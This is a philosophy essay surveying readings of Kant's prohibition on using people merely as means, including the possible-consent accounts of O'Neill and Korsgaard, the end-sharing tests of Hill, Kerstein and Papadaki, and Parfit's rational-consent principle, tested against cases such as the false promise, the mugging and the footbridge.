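A better reply is to apply the test only to people whom the agent uses. Kleingeld notes that in the chapter she criticises, O'Neill did not yet distinguish between using people as means and merely as means, and regarded all use of others as wrong. Someone who accepts the distinction can add the restriction without giving up anything else. The drowning case looks like a problem with how O'Neill first stated her test, and the organ case is much more serious.

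### When someone else took away the power to refuse

Some people can't refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. The unconscious jogger can't refuse resuscitation, so on a simple version of the possible consent reading, the passer-by who saves her uses her merely as a means. One proposed repair counts only cases where the agent has made the other person unable to consent. The passer-by did not cause the jogger's collapse, so on this version he would not be using her merely as a means.

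The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this repair because of a case from Samuel Kerstein's work. One person drugs a man until he is unconscious. A second person, who knew nothing about the drugging and had no part in it, sexually assaults him. The second person did not make the victim unable to refuse, so the repaired test does not imply that he uses the victim merely as a means, though he clearly does. A defender could reply that the repaired test states only one way of using someone merely as a means, and that some other condition explains the assault. But the defender would then have to state that condition, and it would probably explain many of the remaining cases too.

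Korsgaard's original wording works better here than the repair. She asks whether the action depends on the other person's ignorance or powerlessness. An assailant who chooses an unconscious man because he can't resist depends on the man's powerlessness. The rescuer doesn't, since he would do the same for a jogger who could have refused but hadn't. An assailant who doesn't care whether his victim can refuse is a harder case, because his plan might also have worked with a willing partner. To explain what he does wrong, we have to look at his maxim, as with the surgeon.

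Kahn thinks critics often miss this focus on the agent. Kerstein describes a passenger who asks a cab driver to take him to the airport, not knowing that someone has hypnotised the driver into believing he must accept every request. The driver can't refuse, yet the passenger seems to do nothing wrong. Kahn replies that this is a problem only for a patient-focused test, which is based on the situation of the person used. O'Neill and Korsgaard offer agent-focused tests, which are based on the maxim on which the agent acts. If the passenger would have found another cab had the driver objected, his maxim leaves room for a refusal, so he passes.

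He compares this with two ways of thinking about informed consent. We could ask whether the doctor gave the patient enough information, or whether the patient actually has it, and the answers will differ if the patient wasn't listening.

This is a good answer to the cab case, but it helps only agents who don't know that the other person has no choice. A passenger who had heard about the hypnosis and took the cab anyway couldn't use it. A police officer making an arrest can't use it either, because the officer knows that the suspect has no choice.

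### Arrest, self-defence and punishment

Pallikkathayil's main objection is that the possible consent reading forbids uses of force that nearly everyone accepts, as Kant did. As Kahn reports her argument, Kant allowed people to use force to defend themselves, and to make others leave the "state of nature", in which there is no common legal authority, and join a state. He also allowed the state to use force to uphold its laws and punish criminals. In each of these cases, the person subjected to the force cannot prevent it by refusing it.

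The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a man who escapes from two muggers by shoving one into the other. He uses the mugger he shoves, who has no chance to consent or refuse. We could make an exception for people trying to stop someone from using them or others merely as means, but the encyclopedia warns that exceptions like this make an account unwieldy.

Kahn offers two replies on O'Neill's behalf. The first is that force is not part of these agents' fundamental maxims, since someone who fights off an attacker is trying to stay alive, not to coerce people. The second is that we need some force to make consent possible, because people with no protection from robbers can do little to refuse them.

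His second reply is better, but under it the arrest no longer depends on whether this person could have refused. If police protect everyone's ability to refuse, that may be a good reason to have police, but the man in handcuffs still has no opportunity to refuse. His arrest would be permissible because of what policing does for people in general.

Kleingeld's actual consent account faces the same objection. One of her two replies, from a 2020 article, is that an officer who lawfully arrests an escaped convict does not use him as a means, because arresting convicts is the officer's end. An officer who frames an innocent man to prevent a riot does use him as a means. This reply is plausible for arrests but less plausible for punishment when a judge imposes a harsh sentence to deter other people, because the judge then needs the prisoner as an example.

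In her 2024 reply, Kleingeld added that Kant's later political theory justifies state coercion by consent. Kant appealed partly to the imagined consent of the parties to an original contract and partly to the actual consent of "active" citizens to the laws they live under. On this view, the thief has in a sense agreed to his own arrest, because he helped to make the law against theft.

This may well be what Kant thought, and it answers Pallikkathayil's charge that consent readings conflict with his politics, at least where a state already exists. But this answer doesn't cover someone who defends himself where there is no state, or who forces his neighbours to form one, since nobody there has consented to any laws. Kant also excluded women and household servants from active citizenship, so they had to obey laws they had no part in making. For them, only imagined consent is left, which O'Neill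 had good reasons not to trust.

Korsgaard, by contrast, admits that her test sometimes gives the wrong answer. She discusses a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether his intended victim is inside. Kant notoriously said that you must not lie to him. Korsgaard thinks he was right under the Formula of Humanity, which forbids every lie. But she argues that this lie passes Kant's other main test, which is whether an action would still work if everybody did it. The murderer must be hiding his purpose, or he could not expect an answer. He therefore assumes you don't know he is a murderer, so he will believe you even if everyone always lies to murderers.

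She builds a two-level theory from this, modelled on John Rawls's division between principles for a just society and principles for dealing with injustice. The Formula of Humanity governs how we live with people who are doing their part. When we face evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and we may use lies and force to resist lies and force. Even then, we may only do what others in the same circumstances could also do.

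The permission depends on the other person's methods, not on how bad his purposes are. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey to find suitable people to give money to. If you see through him, she can't show that it would be wrong to lie to him to get some of the money, though she thinks you should just tell him you know what he is doing.

Korsgaard treats deception and coercion as parallel wrongs because deception takes away knowledge and coercion takes away power. James Edwin Mahon disputes the parallel, arguing that deception is morally worse and is never permissible just because coercion is. Korsgaard partly agrees. She notes that Kant thought lying worse in itself, and that it should therefore be better to overpower the murderer than to lie to him. If Mahon is right, justifying arrest would not show that the police may also lie to suspects.

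### Surprise parties and a lie that saves a witness

Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy involve lies to people who have done nothing wrong. In one, you are planning a surprise party for your wife, and you lie to her sister about where you will be that afternoon so that the sister will unknowingly mislead your wife. You can't tell the sister the plan because she is bad at keeping secrets. In the other, which comes from Derek Parfit, a criminal will kill an innocent witness unless he believes a certain lie. You tell the witness the lie as if it were true so that she will repeat it to him, because she couldn't lie convincingly. Neither the sister nor the witness has a chance to refuse the part you have given her. Some philosophers are willing to say that you use the sister merely as a means, but this is much harder to say about the witness, whose life you are saving.

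Korsgaard's permission to resist evil covers lying to Brown, but it doesn't obviously cover lying to the witness, who has not deceived or threatened anyone. Korsgaard could say that evil circumstances sometimes justify treating even an innocent person in a way that falls short of the ideal. But a birthday is not an evil circumstance, so the lie to the sister still seems wrong on Korsgaard's account.

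Korsgaard doubts that people can agree in advance to be deceived. A patient can ask her doctor not to tell her if she is dying, but she is then agreeing to be uninformed rather than deceived, and if she later asks the doctor outright, she won't know whether to believe the answer. Korsgaard also suggests that you would stop trusting someone once you had given them general permission to lie to you. Her view seems too strict for surprise parties, since a woman can tell her family that she loves surprises and still fall for one three years later. But this exception covers only people who have said something similar, and the witness hasn't.

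O'Neill can allow the party more easily because she looks only at fundamental maxims. On her view, jokes and surprises between friends are not deceptions, although the same tricks could be fraudulent or seriously disrespectful if they served another maxim. Kahn concedes that this may seem sophistical, since we then have to ask when a deception is really a deception, but he thinks the question is worth asking.

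O'Neill needs a way to tell whether a lie is incidental or fundamental to what someone is doing. The party planner says that he is basically trying to please his wife. A swindler might say, just as sincerely, that he is basically trying to feed his children. Unless the test includes a reason to treat the lie as incidental in one case and fundamental in the other, we are sorting the cases by our prior sense of which lies are acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests one difference that does not depend on ranking maxims. The sister could want the party to stay a secret, and the witness could want Brown to believe the lie, but the swindler's victim could ordinarily hardly want to lose her savings.

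## Sharing the agent's end as the test

On the shared-ends reading, an agent uses someone merely as a means if that person cannot share the end for which the agent uses them. The swindler's victim can hardly want what the swindler is after, but the sister can want the party to stay a secret, so on this reading only the victim is used merely as a means.

### Why ends and not consent

Kant's text gives this reading some support. Before mentioning agreement, he objects that the lender doesn't contain the borrower's end. When he turns to attacks on freedom and property, he writes only about ends.

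Kahn also doubts that Kant was writing about consent at all. In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, he collects twenty other passages in which Kant uses *einstimmen* or a related word, and argues that "consent" is strained or makes no sense in sixteen of them. In one, Kant writes that a person's opinion of his own worth comes to nothing without *Einstimmung* with the moral law, where the word can mean "alignment" but not "consent". But one of the other four passages closely matches the false promise passage. It says that a public law is not rightful if a whole people could not possibly give it their *Einstimmung*, and "consent" fits that very well. So Kahn's count shows that the word need not mean consent, but not that it means something else in the false promise passage.

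Kahn doesn't think the phrase about ends can define the prohibition either. Kant seems to say that we value people as ends when we treat them as able to contain the end of our action. If so, an action that fails this condition fails to treat someone as an end, but many such actions don't use anybody merely as a means. Letting the swimmer drown is one example. Here too, the obvious fix is to apply the test only to people the agent uses.

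### Which end, and what "cannot" means

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people share an end if both are trying to bring it about or have chosen to try. But people usually act for a chain of ends. A violinist might use someone to improve her playing, so that she can earn a good living in an orchestra, so that she can put her little sisters through college.

If the test compared ultimate ends, the borrower who lies to fund cancer research could pass it, and some harmless conduct would fail. A man who buys a coffee to stay awake for a burglary has an ultimate end that the barista would reject, but he doesn't use her merely as a means by buying it. Defenders of the test therefore compare only proximate, or direct, ends, and the burglar's proximate end is to get a coffee.

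The word "cannot" is harder to interpret. Kleingeld avoids this difficulty because, on her reading, the lender simply hasn't adopted the borrower's end. But Hill holds that it is "not relevant" whether the other person happens to adopt the agent's end. Philosophers who agree with Hill on this have to explain what would make sharing an end impossible, and they have offered three explanations.

### A contradiction in the idea of a loan

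Hill's own explanation is that the lender logically cannot share the borrower's end of never repaying. To lend money rather than give it away, a person must believe that it will be repaid, so someone who shared that end would not be making a loan.

This explains the false promise, but it doesn't work for robbery. Samuel Kerstein, who examined each of these tests in *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009), objected with a case like this one. A loiterer points a gun at a passer-by and demands $100. She has been meaning to give this man $100, but she doesn't recognise him and hands over the money because of the gun. She shares his end of getting $100 from her, so sharing it is logically possible, and the test doesn't condemn the mugging.

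Even in the loan case, a lender might share the borrower's end of not repaying. He might make the loan believing that she will repay him but wishing that she wouldn't, because a default would ruin her reputation and he would enjoy that. Papadaki (2016), replying to Kerstein in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, denies that this is possible, because she thinks that a lender must also want and hope to get the money back.

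That seems wrong about lending. A moneylender who hopes a borrower will default so that he can take her house has still lent her the money. Even if Papadaki were right about loans, that would not help with the mugging, because you can rob someone who wanted you to have the money.

### Keeping someone from choosing

For Korsgaard, other people can't share your end when your way of acting keeps them from choosing whether to contribute to it. The lender thinks she is contributing to the borrower's having her money for a while, but she is actually contributing to his keeping it for good. Korsgaard adds that it makes no difference whether the lender would have minded, because she never got the chance to choose that end.

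This gives the right result for the mugging. The passer-by wanted the loiterer to have $100, but the gun kept her from deciding whether to give it to him.

Korsgaard's deeper reason for caring about the choice starts from Kant's claim that a good end must be one that every reasonable person can want. She takes this to mean that everyone who contributes to an end gets, in effect, to vote on it. A person can start a chain of events by deciding to, whereas a tool only passes along what something else started. If you bypass someone's decision, you make her a link in a chain that you started, as a tool would be. On this view, the end cannot be good, however pleasant the result, because some of the people who brought it about had no vote.

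This test condemns some harmless conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes young men hiking in the Rocky Mountains who are out of water and unsure of the way down. They spot a hiker they had seen parking near their car, and they follow him to safety. They could tell him what they are doing, but they are embarrassed and make sure he doesn't notice them. They use his knowledge of the mountain and keep him from choosing whether to help, so on this test they use him merely as a means. Many people would say they did nothing wrong, or at worst something a little undignified.

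Korsgaard presents her test about ends as "a similar analysis" to her test about assent, but the two give different results for the young men and the hiker. The young men hide to save face, but their plan doesn't depend on the hiker's ignorance or powerlessness, since he would lead them down just as well if he knew they were there. So they pass the assent test, unless hiding counts as part of what they are trying to do, but fail the test about ends. The assent test seems the better of the two.

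### Ends that defeat each other

Kerstein developed a third explanation, that sharing the agent's end would be irrational given what else the person wants. It relies on a principle in the *Groundwork* that Hill calls the hypothetical imperative: anyone who wills an end ought either to will the necessary means in their power or to give up the end.

Suppose a woman has decided to buy a house now and has just enough for the down payment, but then decides to give that money to her niece. She can't consistently will both, because the gift would use up her only means of buying the house. She isn't obliged to buy it, though, and can rationally drop that plan and make the gift. The "ought" applies to the combination of willing the end and not willing the means, which she can avoid either by giving up the end or by willing the means.

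That flexibility explains why the account has two parts. A person cannot share an agent's end if:

- the person has some other end, and pursuing both at once would violate the hypothetical imperative,
- and the person would be unwilling to give that other end up, even knowing the likely effects of the agent's success.

Without the second part, nobody could share an end that conflicted with one of their own, even if they were willing to change their plans.

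Suppose a doctor wants to remove a healthy patient's heart and lungs for transplant, which would kill the patient. The patient plans to go to his daughter's wedding, and he has to be alive to do so. If he also willed the doctor's end, he would be willing his own end to fail. He could avoid the conflict by giving up the wedding. If he would not, even knowing that his organs would save other people, he cannot share the doctor's end, and the doctor would be using him merely as a means.

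The lost hikers easily pass this test because their proximate end is to get down the mountain, which is unlikely to conflict with anything the stranger wants. The false promise ordinarily fails it because the lender needs his money for rent and groceries.

The mugging is a harder case for this test. If the passer-by wants the loiterer to have $100, his getting it from her doesn't defeat any of her ends. She can share his end without being irrational, so this test has the same gap as Hill's.

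It also condemns people who compete fairly. Suppose two tennis players each want to finish the year as the top player, and only one can. Each uses the other in trying to win, since a match requires an opponent. Neither can share the other's end without giving up her own, which she won't do. So by this test each uses the other merely as a means, even if both follow every rule. Korsgaard's version does better, because each player chose to enter and can pull out.

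A player who is a point away from the title is trying to win it. A defender of the test could reply that the players' proximate end is only to play a proper match, which both want, but this description leaves out her aim of winning and seems chosen to save the test.

### Where ends and consent come apart

Kerstein's version of end-sharing and the possible consent reading often give opposite answers. The table uses the simple form of possible consent, in which a person can consent only if they could stop the use by refusing.

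| Person used | Could this person stop the use by refusing? | Could this person share the proximate end? |
|---|---|---|
| Lender who receives a false promise | No | No |
| Hiker whom the lost men follow | No | Yes |
| Unconscious jogger who needs resuscitation | No | Yes |
| Sister who helps with a surprise party unawares | No | Yes |
| Passer-by who wants the mugger to have the money | No | Yes |
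| Rival in a tennis tournament | Yes | No |

The possible consent test protects people's control over what others do with them, and the end-sharing test protects what they are trying to achieve. A wrongdoer usually interferes with both. When only control is affected, the end-sharing test seems right about the jogger and wrong about the passer-by. The strangers who unknowingly help an AI agent compare sales emails are in much the same position as the hiker, because finding out which wording works better need not stop them from getting anything they want.

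The result of the shared-end test depends on which of a person's ends we count. Suppose someone takes a banknote from the coat of a rich man who will never miss it. If we count only the man's plans for his money, he can share the thief's end, since none of those plans depends on one banknote. The test gives the right answer about the theft if we also count his end of deciding who gets his money. But people have similar ends about nearly everything, including who may follow them down a mountain. If all of those count, a person can almost never share the end of someone who uses him in a way he would refuse, and the test becomes one about what people would agree to.

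The test also protects people least when they want little for themselves. A wife who has learned to want only what her husband wants can share almost any end he has.

### Kerstein's hybrid

Kerstein combines the two tests. On his hybrid account, an agent uses someone merely as a means if she could reasonably believe neither that he can consent to the use nor that he can share her proximate end. She has to fail both tests, so the account clears everyone in the table who has a "yes" in either column, except the mugger.

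The mugger still fails the test because of the words "reasonably believe". The passer-by does want him to have the money, but the mugger doesn't know this, and people who need a gun to get money can't reasonably assume that their victims want to part with it. The hypnotised cab driver is the reverse case, since the passenger has every reason to think that the driver can refuse. Kerstein leaves Kant's maxims out of his account because it is hard to say what a maxim is. Still, his account judges agents partly by how things look to them, which is part of what O'Neill uses maxims for.

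The account needs an exception for people who resist attack. When a man escapes two muggers by shoving one into the other, the mugger he shoves can't consent to it, and he can't share the man's end of getting away because he wants the man's wallet. Kerstein thinks that strong enough reasons can outweigh the prohibition, but he also adds an exception to the account itself. It applies when the only thing that rationally prevents the other person from sharing the agent's end is that he is using someone who, as far as he could reasonably believe, can neither consent nor share his end. The mugger is doing this, so the exception covers the shove.

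But the exception doesn't cover everyone whom we may resist. Suppose the two attackers want to kill the man because they hate him, not to rob him. They aren't using him for anything, so the exception doesn't apply, and if he shoves one of them into the other, he uses that attacker merely as a means. The account of dignity in Kerstein's 2013 book *How to Treat Persons* has a wider exception that also covers resistance to people who treat others merely as obstacles. The exception here would need to be widened in a similar way.

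The hybrid account also fails to condemn some actions that the possible consent reading rightly condemns. Suppose a hospital secretly tests two harmless dressings on its patients to find out which heals faster. The patients can't refuse, but they would presumably be glad to know the answer, so the hospital can reasonably believe that they share its end, and the account does not condemn the test. Kerstein can reply that his condition is only sufficient, so an action that doesn't meet it may still be wrong, and may even use people merely as means in some other way. That is a fair defence of the account's logic, but people expect this principle to explain what is wrong with covert research on patients.

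*How to Treat Persons*, a review of Kerstein's 2013 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects to his whole method of defining using someone merely as a means with as few moral terms as possible. His principles sometimes run to several sentences, and the reviewer thinks nobody could absorb principles that long or use them when deciding what to do. The reviewer also thinks principles at this level need some moral content for people to apply them intelligently. The complaint about length fits the 2009 article too, where the strict version of the exception for resisting attack takes more than seventy words.

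Avoiding moral terms is useful, however, because if a definition mentions only what people believe, want and can refuse, we can work out what it implies without first agreeing about rights or dignity. The reviewer suggests keeping Kerstein's conditions as a list of things a conscientious person should notice. That would make them easier to live by, but we could no longer use them to settle a disputed case.

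### Papadaki's reply

Papadaki thinks no hybrid is necessary, because the end-sharing and possible consent accounts can both withstand Kerstein's objections. She is willing to use moral notions where he avoids them.

To handle the case of the hikers, she suggests adding a condition about rights to Korsgaard's version. The other person cannot share your end if you keep him from choosing whether to contribute to it and he has a right to make that choice. The passer-by has a right to decide who gets her money, so the mugger still fails the test. The man on the mountain probably has no right to decide whether other people walk down behind him, so the hikers pass. The amendment would also explain why you may let a stranger's body shade your eyes without his permission, and why the hospital may not secretly test dressings on its patients.

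These answers are correct, but they depend mostly on whether the person has a right. We need a theory of rights to know whether the sister has a right not to be misled about a birthday party, and the idea of sharing an end doesn't supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Korsgaard or Kant would have wanted the account to depend on such a theory.

Papadaki also appeals to an end that rational beings ought to have, whatever they happen to want. In the passage that Kahn quotes, an agent does not treat someone merely as a means if that person could refuse the treatment only by giving up an end that he is "rationally compelled to have", namely respect for humanity. The mugger who objects to being shoved is insisting on a robbery, which he can't carry out while respecting his victim. The same is true of the two attackers who kill from hatred, so Papadaki's account covers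 a case that Kerstein's exception misses. Appealing to ends that people ought to have could also help with the case of the wife who wants only what her husband wants, because she ought to respect humanity in herself even if she doesn't.

Kahn objects that this is circular. Papadaki's account of when someone uses another person merely as a means depends on what respect for humanity requires, which includes not using people merely as means. She could say she means respect broadly, as covering the whole Formula of Humanity, but the formula also includes that prohibition.

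He also argues that her condition would excuse anyone whose victim is unable to consent, since the victim's not consenting then doesn't commit the victim to anything. This second objection seems mistaken. As Kahn quotes it, the condition excuses an agent only when refusing would commit the other person to giving up respect for humanity, so it doesn't excuse an agent whose victim is committed to nothing.

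The circularity matters less when the lack of respect is obvious. We don't need a definition of "merely as a means" to see that a robber lacks respect for the person he is robbing. But suppose a patient refuses to let researchers use his leftover blood in a study that could save many lives. People disagree about whether his refusal shows a lack of respect for humanity or whether ignoring it would, and we have to settle that before we can apply Papadaki's condition.

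## Rational consent as the test

Papadaki relies on one end that she thinks every rational being ought to have, whereas Derek Parfit considers all of a person's reasons. In *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002), he argued that we should treat people only in ways to which they could rationally consent, an idea he developed in *On What Matters* (2011). Treatment passes his test if the person would have good enough reasons to agree to it, even if nobody asks her and even if she would refuse.

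### From choices to reasons

Parfit begins with Kant's remark that the lender "cannot possibly agree" to the false promise. Korsgaard and O'Neill take Kant to mean that the lender has no chance to agree or refuse. Parfit thinks this commits them to the Choice-Giving Principle, on which it is wrong to deny people the opportunity to choose how we treat them. That principle doesn't protect people we can't contact, since we aren't denying them a choice when we can't offer one. So he also considers a Veto Principle, which forbids treating people in any way they don't consent to, or wouldn't consent to if they had the opportunity.

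He argues that both principles are clearly false. It may be all right to marry the person another man loves, advise a publisher against his book, or take the last life jacket before he reaches it. When an act seriously affects several people, at most one of them can have the final say. There may be nothing they would all accept, in which case these principles imply that we can't avoid acting wrongly.

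This criticism of Korsgaard and O'Neill is rather quick. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* (2011), a post on a blog about Kant, remarks that they have cause to complain about how briefly Parfit treats them. If their test covers only people whom the agent uses, it doesn't condemn the rival suitor or the publisher's adviser, because neither uses anybody. But this restriction doesn't help their test when an agent uses several people who want different things.

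Parfit's own reading starts from ordinary speech. When people say "I cannot possibly consent to that proposal", they usually mean that they have decisive reasons to refuse, and he suggests that Kant meant this too. His best evidence is that Kant also asks whether the other person can share the agent's end. We need to ask that only when we, rather than they, decide what we do to them, and then we should ask whether they could *rationally* share our end. In a later draft, according to *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (III)* (2011), Parfit added that people who agree on an end may still disagree about the means, so his test applies to the whole way we treat them.

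He also points to Kant's examples of attacks on freedom and property, whose victims often know what is happening to them. But Korsgaard's account already covers these victims, because they lack power. The wider textual case is also weak, because Kant mentions consent in only one of the four examples to which he applies the Formula of Humanity, as *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* notes.

### What the principle requires

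According to the later version of Parfit's Consent Principle, it is wrong to treat people in any way that they would lack sufficient reasons to consent to if they knew the relevant facts and had the power to choose how we treat them.

The test is what people would agree to if they knew the relevant facts, because people can have reasons they don't know about. If walnuts would kill you, you have a reason to avoid them even before your doctor tells you so, and whether you would agree to eat them without knowing the danger doesn't count.

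The condition about power concerns what Parfit calls consent in the "act-affecting" sense. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010) explains that this kind of consent is an attitude rather than a statement. You consent if you would let the act happen if it were up to you. An employee might have good reason to say yes to a plan because her boss likes agreeable people and will go ahead anyway. But she might not have good reason to allow the plan if her answer decided whether it went ahead.

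An act passes the test if the person has sufficient reason to consent to it, even if that reason is not decisive. You have sufficient reason to do something if your reasons for doing anything else are not stronger. You have decisive reason to do it if your reasons for it are stronger than your reasons for doing anything else. Often you have sufficient reason to do either of two things, so you could rationally consent or refuse. An act can therefore pass the test even though the person would in fact refuse.

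### Earthquake

Parfit's main example is a case he calls Earthquake. You and a stranger named Black are trapped in slowly collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. If the choice were yours, you could rationally choose to save your leg, because that would be much better for you. You could also rationally choose to save Black's life, because you could regard her well-being as mattering as much as yours, and dying is much worse than losing a leg. But if Black is young and can expect a good life, she doesn't have sufficient reason to die so that you can keep your leg.

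Saving Black is therefore the only act to which both of you could rationally consent, so the principle implies that the rescuers ought to save her, whether or not you both actually agree. This is the right answer, and neither the Choice-Giving Principle nor the Veto Principle implies it.

The result depends heavily on Parfit's view that reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving or doing. If you want to relieve somebody's pain, your reason to help is the fact that makes relieving it worth wanting, and you would have that reason even if you didn't care. Desires matter only indirectly, for example because you would enjoy getting what you want or because going without it would distract you. Parfit therefore rejects the view, held by many philosophers and economists, that our reasons come from our desires or aims, so that we have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil them. He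 also rejects the view that we always have most reason to do what would be best for ourselves.

On this view, some of our reasons are personal and others are impartial. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought we always have sufficient reason to do what is best for ourselves, and also sufficient reason to do what would benefit people most. Parfit's view is looser. He thinks that things besides well-being are worth caring about, and that there is often no precise truth about how strong one reason is compared with another. This imprecision makes a wide range of choices rational, including some large sacrifices.

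If either of the rival views were true, the principle would fail in Earthquake. On the self-interest view, you couldn't rationally agree to lose your leg and Black couldn't rationally agree to die, so the rescuers would act wrongly whatever they did. The same would follow on the desire-based view if each of you cared most about yourself. Parfit accepts this, and says that anyone who holds either view must reject the Consent Principle. This is a serious drawback in a moral test, because we can't apply Parfit's principle without settling what reasons are, whereas we can find out whether a borrower deceived a lender without settling that.

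### Agreeing to lies and force

Korsgaard doubted that people can consent to being deceived, even in advance. Parfit thinks the obstacle is only technical. In a simpler version of the witness case, a woman asks you whether Grey committed a murder. He did, but if she learned this, she couldn't hide it from him, and Grey would kill her as well. You can't ask her to consent to a lie without making the lie fail. If people could erase particular memories, though, she could agree to the lie and then forget the conversation. Parfit says he would be "a moral idiot" if he thought this life-saving lie was wrong because she can't erase her memories.

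People can also rationally consent to being forced. Before there were anaesthetics, patients agreed to be held down during surgery, knowing that pain would distort their judgement. Most of us would also vote for a law that forces everyone, ourselves included, to pay taxes. So Parfit thinks that the nature of deception and coercion doesn't make consent impossible, and that people can rationally consent to some acts of both kinds.

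This gives him easy answers to several cases that are difficult for the other readings. The collapsed jogger has sufficient reason to want resuscitation. The stranger whose body shades a woman's eyes has sufficient reason to let her stand there, even if he complains. A thief has some personal reason to want to escape arrest, but he also has impartial reasons to accept a system of laws that protects everyone. He could rationally act on those impartial reasons, so the principle doesn't need a special exception for the police.

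Parfit also has an answer to the case of the passer-by who wanted the mugger to have her money. She shares the mugger's end, but he forces her to serve it, and Parfit thinks she could not rationally consent to being forced. This seems right, but it creates a problem for Parfit, because it suggests that people can never rationally consent to being treated in some way without their actual consent.

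### When the person refuses

Parfit credits Ingmar Persson with an objection to the Consent Principle, under which an act is wrong whenever the person affected could not rationally agree to it. If nobody could rationally agree to being treated in some way without her consent, then every act to which someone doesn't or wouldn't consent is wrong, and the Consent Principle implies the Veto Principle.

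The argument is plausible for some acts. A rapist can't defend himself by claiming that his victim could have rationally agreed to have sex with him, because she didn't agree, and she could not have rationally agreed to sex without her actual consent.

But the second step is confusing, since nobody can rationally give and refuse consent at the same moment. Parfit therefore revised the principle in his lectures so that the test is whether people could rationally have given *unconditional* consent in advance, meaning consent they could not later take back. Hardly anyone could rationally give such consent to sex, because whether a person consents at the time greatly affects what kind of act it is. But a patient before anaesthetics existed could rationally give it to a surgeon. And you could rationally tell the rescuers to save Black even if you later changed your mind, because changing your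 mind would not make losing a leg significantly worse.

Parfit dealt with refusals more directly in *On What Matters*. According to *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)*, he added a Rights Principle, on which everyone has rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. A refusal counts only if the person understands the relevant facts well enough. Infants and people on seriously distorting drugs don't meet this condition, and a milder distortion gives a decision less weight without cancelling it. Present consent matters more than past consent, which matters more than approval afterwards. The post calls the exclusion of drunk people "rather problematic", with good reason, since it would be terrible to discount a drunk person's refusal of sex.

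The Rights Principle gives people the protection that the Consent Principle leaves out, but it is hard to say which acts it covers. The patients in the hospital that secretly compares two harmless dressings would have sufficient reason to agree, so the Consent Principle doesn't forbid the trial. The same is true of the strangers whose replies help an AI agent choose between two sales emails. If these people have a complaint, it must be that they had a right to be asked, and their reasons for agreeing don't settle whether they had that right.

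### The footbridge

The most surprising result comes from a set of rescue cases. In each, five strangers will die unless we act, and a sixth, White, will die if we do.

In the first case, Lifeboat, a rising tide is about to cover two rocks. White is on one and the five are on the other, and we have time to reach only one rock. In Tunnel, a runaway train is heading for the five, and we can switch it into another tunnel, where it will kill White. In Bridge, usually called the footbridge case, there is no other tunnel. White is standing on a trapdoor above the track, and we can save the five only by opening it by remote control, so that she falls in front of the train and triggers its automatic brake.

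Most people think that we may save the five in Lifeboat and Tunnel but not in Bridge, where we would kill White as a means. Parfit argues that the Consent Principle can't support this distinction:

1. In Lifeboat, White could rationally save herself, but she could also rationally choose that the five live. Allan Gibbard, reviewing *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books, sums up a similar case by saying that reason permits this sacrifice without requiring it.
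2. In Tunnel, White could rationally redirect the train towards herself. Dying this way is no worse for her than drowning on a rock.
3. In Bridge, she could rationally jump. She has no reason to prefer dying as a side effect of the rescue to dying as the means of it. If anything, Parfit says, the second is better, because her death then does some good.
4. If she could rationally kill herself to save the five, she could rationally consent to our killing her to save them.
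5. So the principle permits us to open the trapdoor, even if she would in fact refuse.

The test may even require us to kill White, because the five must also be able to consent to what we do. It is not clear that they could rationally consent, on nonmoral grounds, to our letting them die to spare her. If they couldn't, sparing her is wrong and we are required to kill her. Parfit admits that many of us would find this hard to believe. Gibbard raises the same difficulty for Kantians who say that cutting up a healthy man for his organs is wrong because he couldn't consent, since the patients who die without the organs don't consent to that either.

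The fourth step is the weakest. Parfit himself says that a person's consent at the time changes the nature of a sexual act so much that almost nobody could rationally give it up in advance. A critic can say the same about White, because jumping is something she does, whereas falling through the trapdoor is something we do to her. Parfit would reply that death is about equally bad for her either way. That is true if we count only what she loses by dying, but people also have reasons to care about who decides to end their lives. Parfit's imprecise comparisons don't settle whether these reasons are strong enough to make consent irrational when five lives are at stake.

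Gibbard reports that Allen Wood objects to using lifeboat cases to test principles, because they leave out the social and institutional facts that ordinarily matter to us and that have trained our intuitions. That is a fair reason to be wary of our reactions to the trapdoor, but it doesn't explain why the principle would give a better result if we put those facts back in.

Parfit says that killing White may be wrong, but that the Consent Principle doesn't explain why. If people have a right not to be killed without their consent, the Rights Principle could explain it, but we would then be relying on her right rather than on what she could rationally accept.

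Parfit also doesn't think that "merely as a means" explains it. He places the Consent Principle in the other half of Kant's formula, as part of what it is to treat people as ends in themselves. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (II)* (2011) observes that he kept the two ideas separate, from the 2002 lectures through his later drafts. He thinks that whether we treat White merely as a means depends on our attitudes and on what we would be prepared to do to her. If we would never treat anyone in a way to which they could not rationally consent, he thinks that is enough to show that we are not treating her merely as a means when we open the trapdoor. But he doesn't say that everyone who breaks the Consent Principle uses someone merely as a means, so philosophers who want rational consent to *define* the prohibition have to go further than he did.

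### Does consent add anything?

Critics also doubt that consent has any real role in Parfit's principle. We work out what people could rationally agree to by looking at their reasons, so perhaps we should appeal to those reasons directly.

One version of this worry is that our answers will simply follow our moral views. Whether people say that you could rationally consent will depend on whether they think it right to save Black. Parfit replies that when we apply the test, we must set aside people's beliefs about which acts are wrong. He adds that the test can surprise us. Someone who is sure that it is wrong to open the trapdoor should still admit that White would have no reason to mind dying as a means more than dying as a side effect. This is a good reply, because a principle that merely repeated our moral beliefs could hardly give us reason to doubt them.

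On the other version, which is harder to answer, an act may be wrong because of the facts that give people decisive reasons to refuse it, and their inability to consent may be only a sign of those facts. Parfit imagines an act utilitarian who claims that everyone could rationally consent to all and only the acts that benefit people most. He says that if this were true, it would give us a *further* reason to do those acts.

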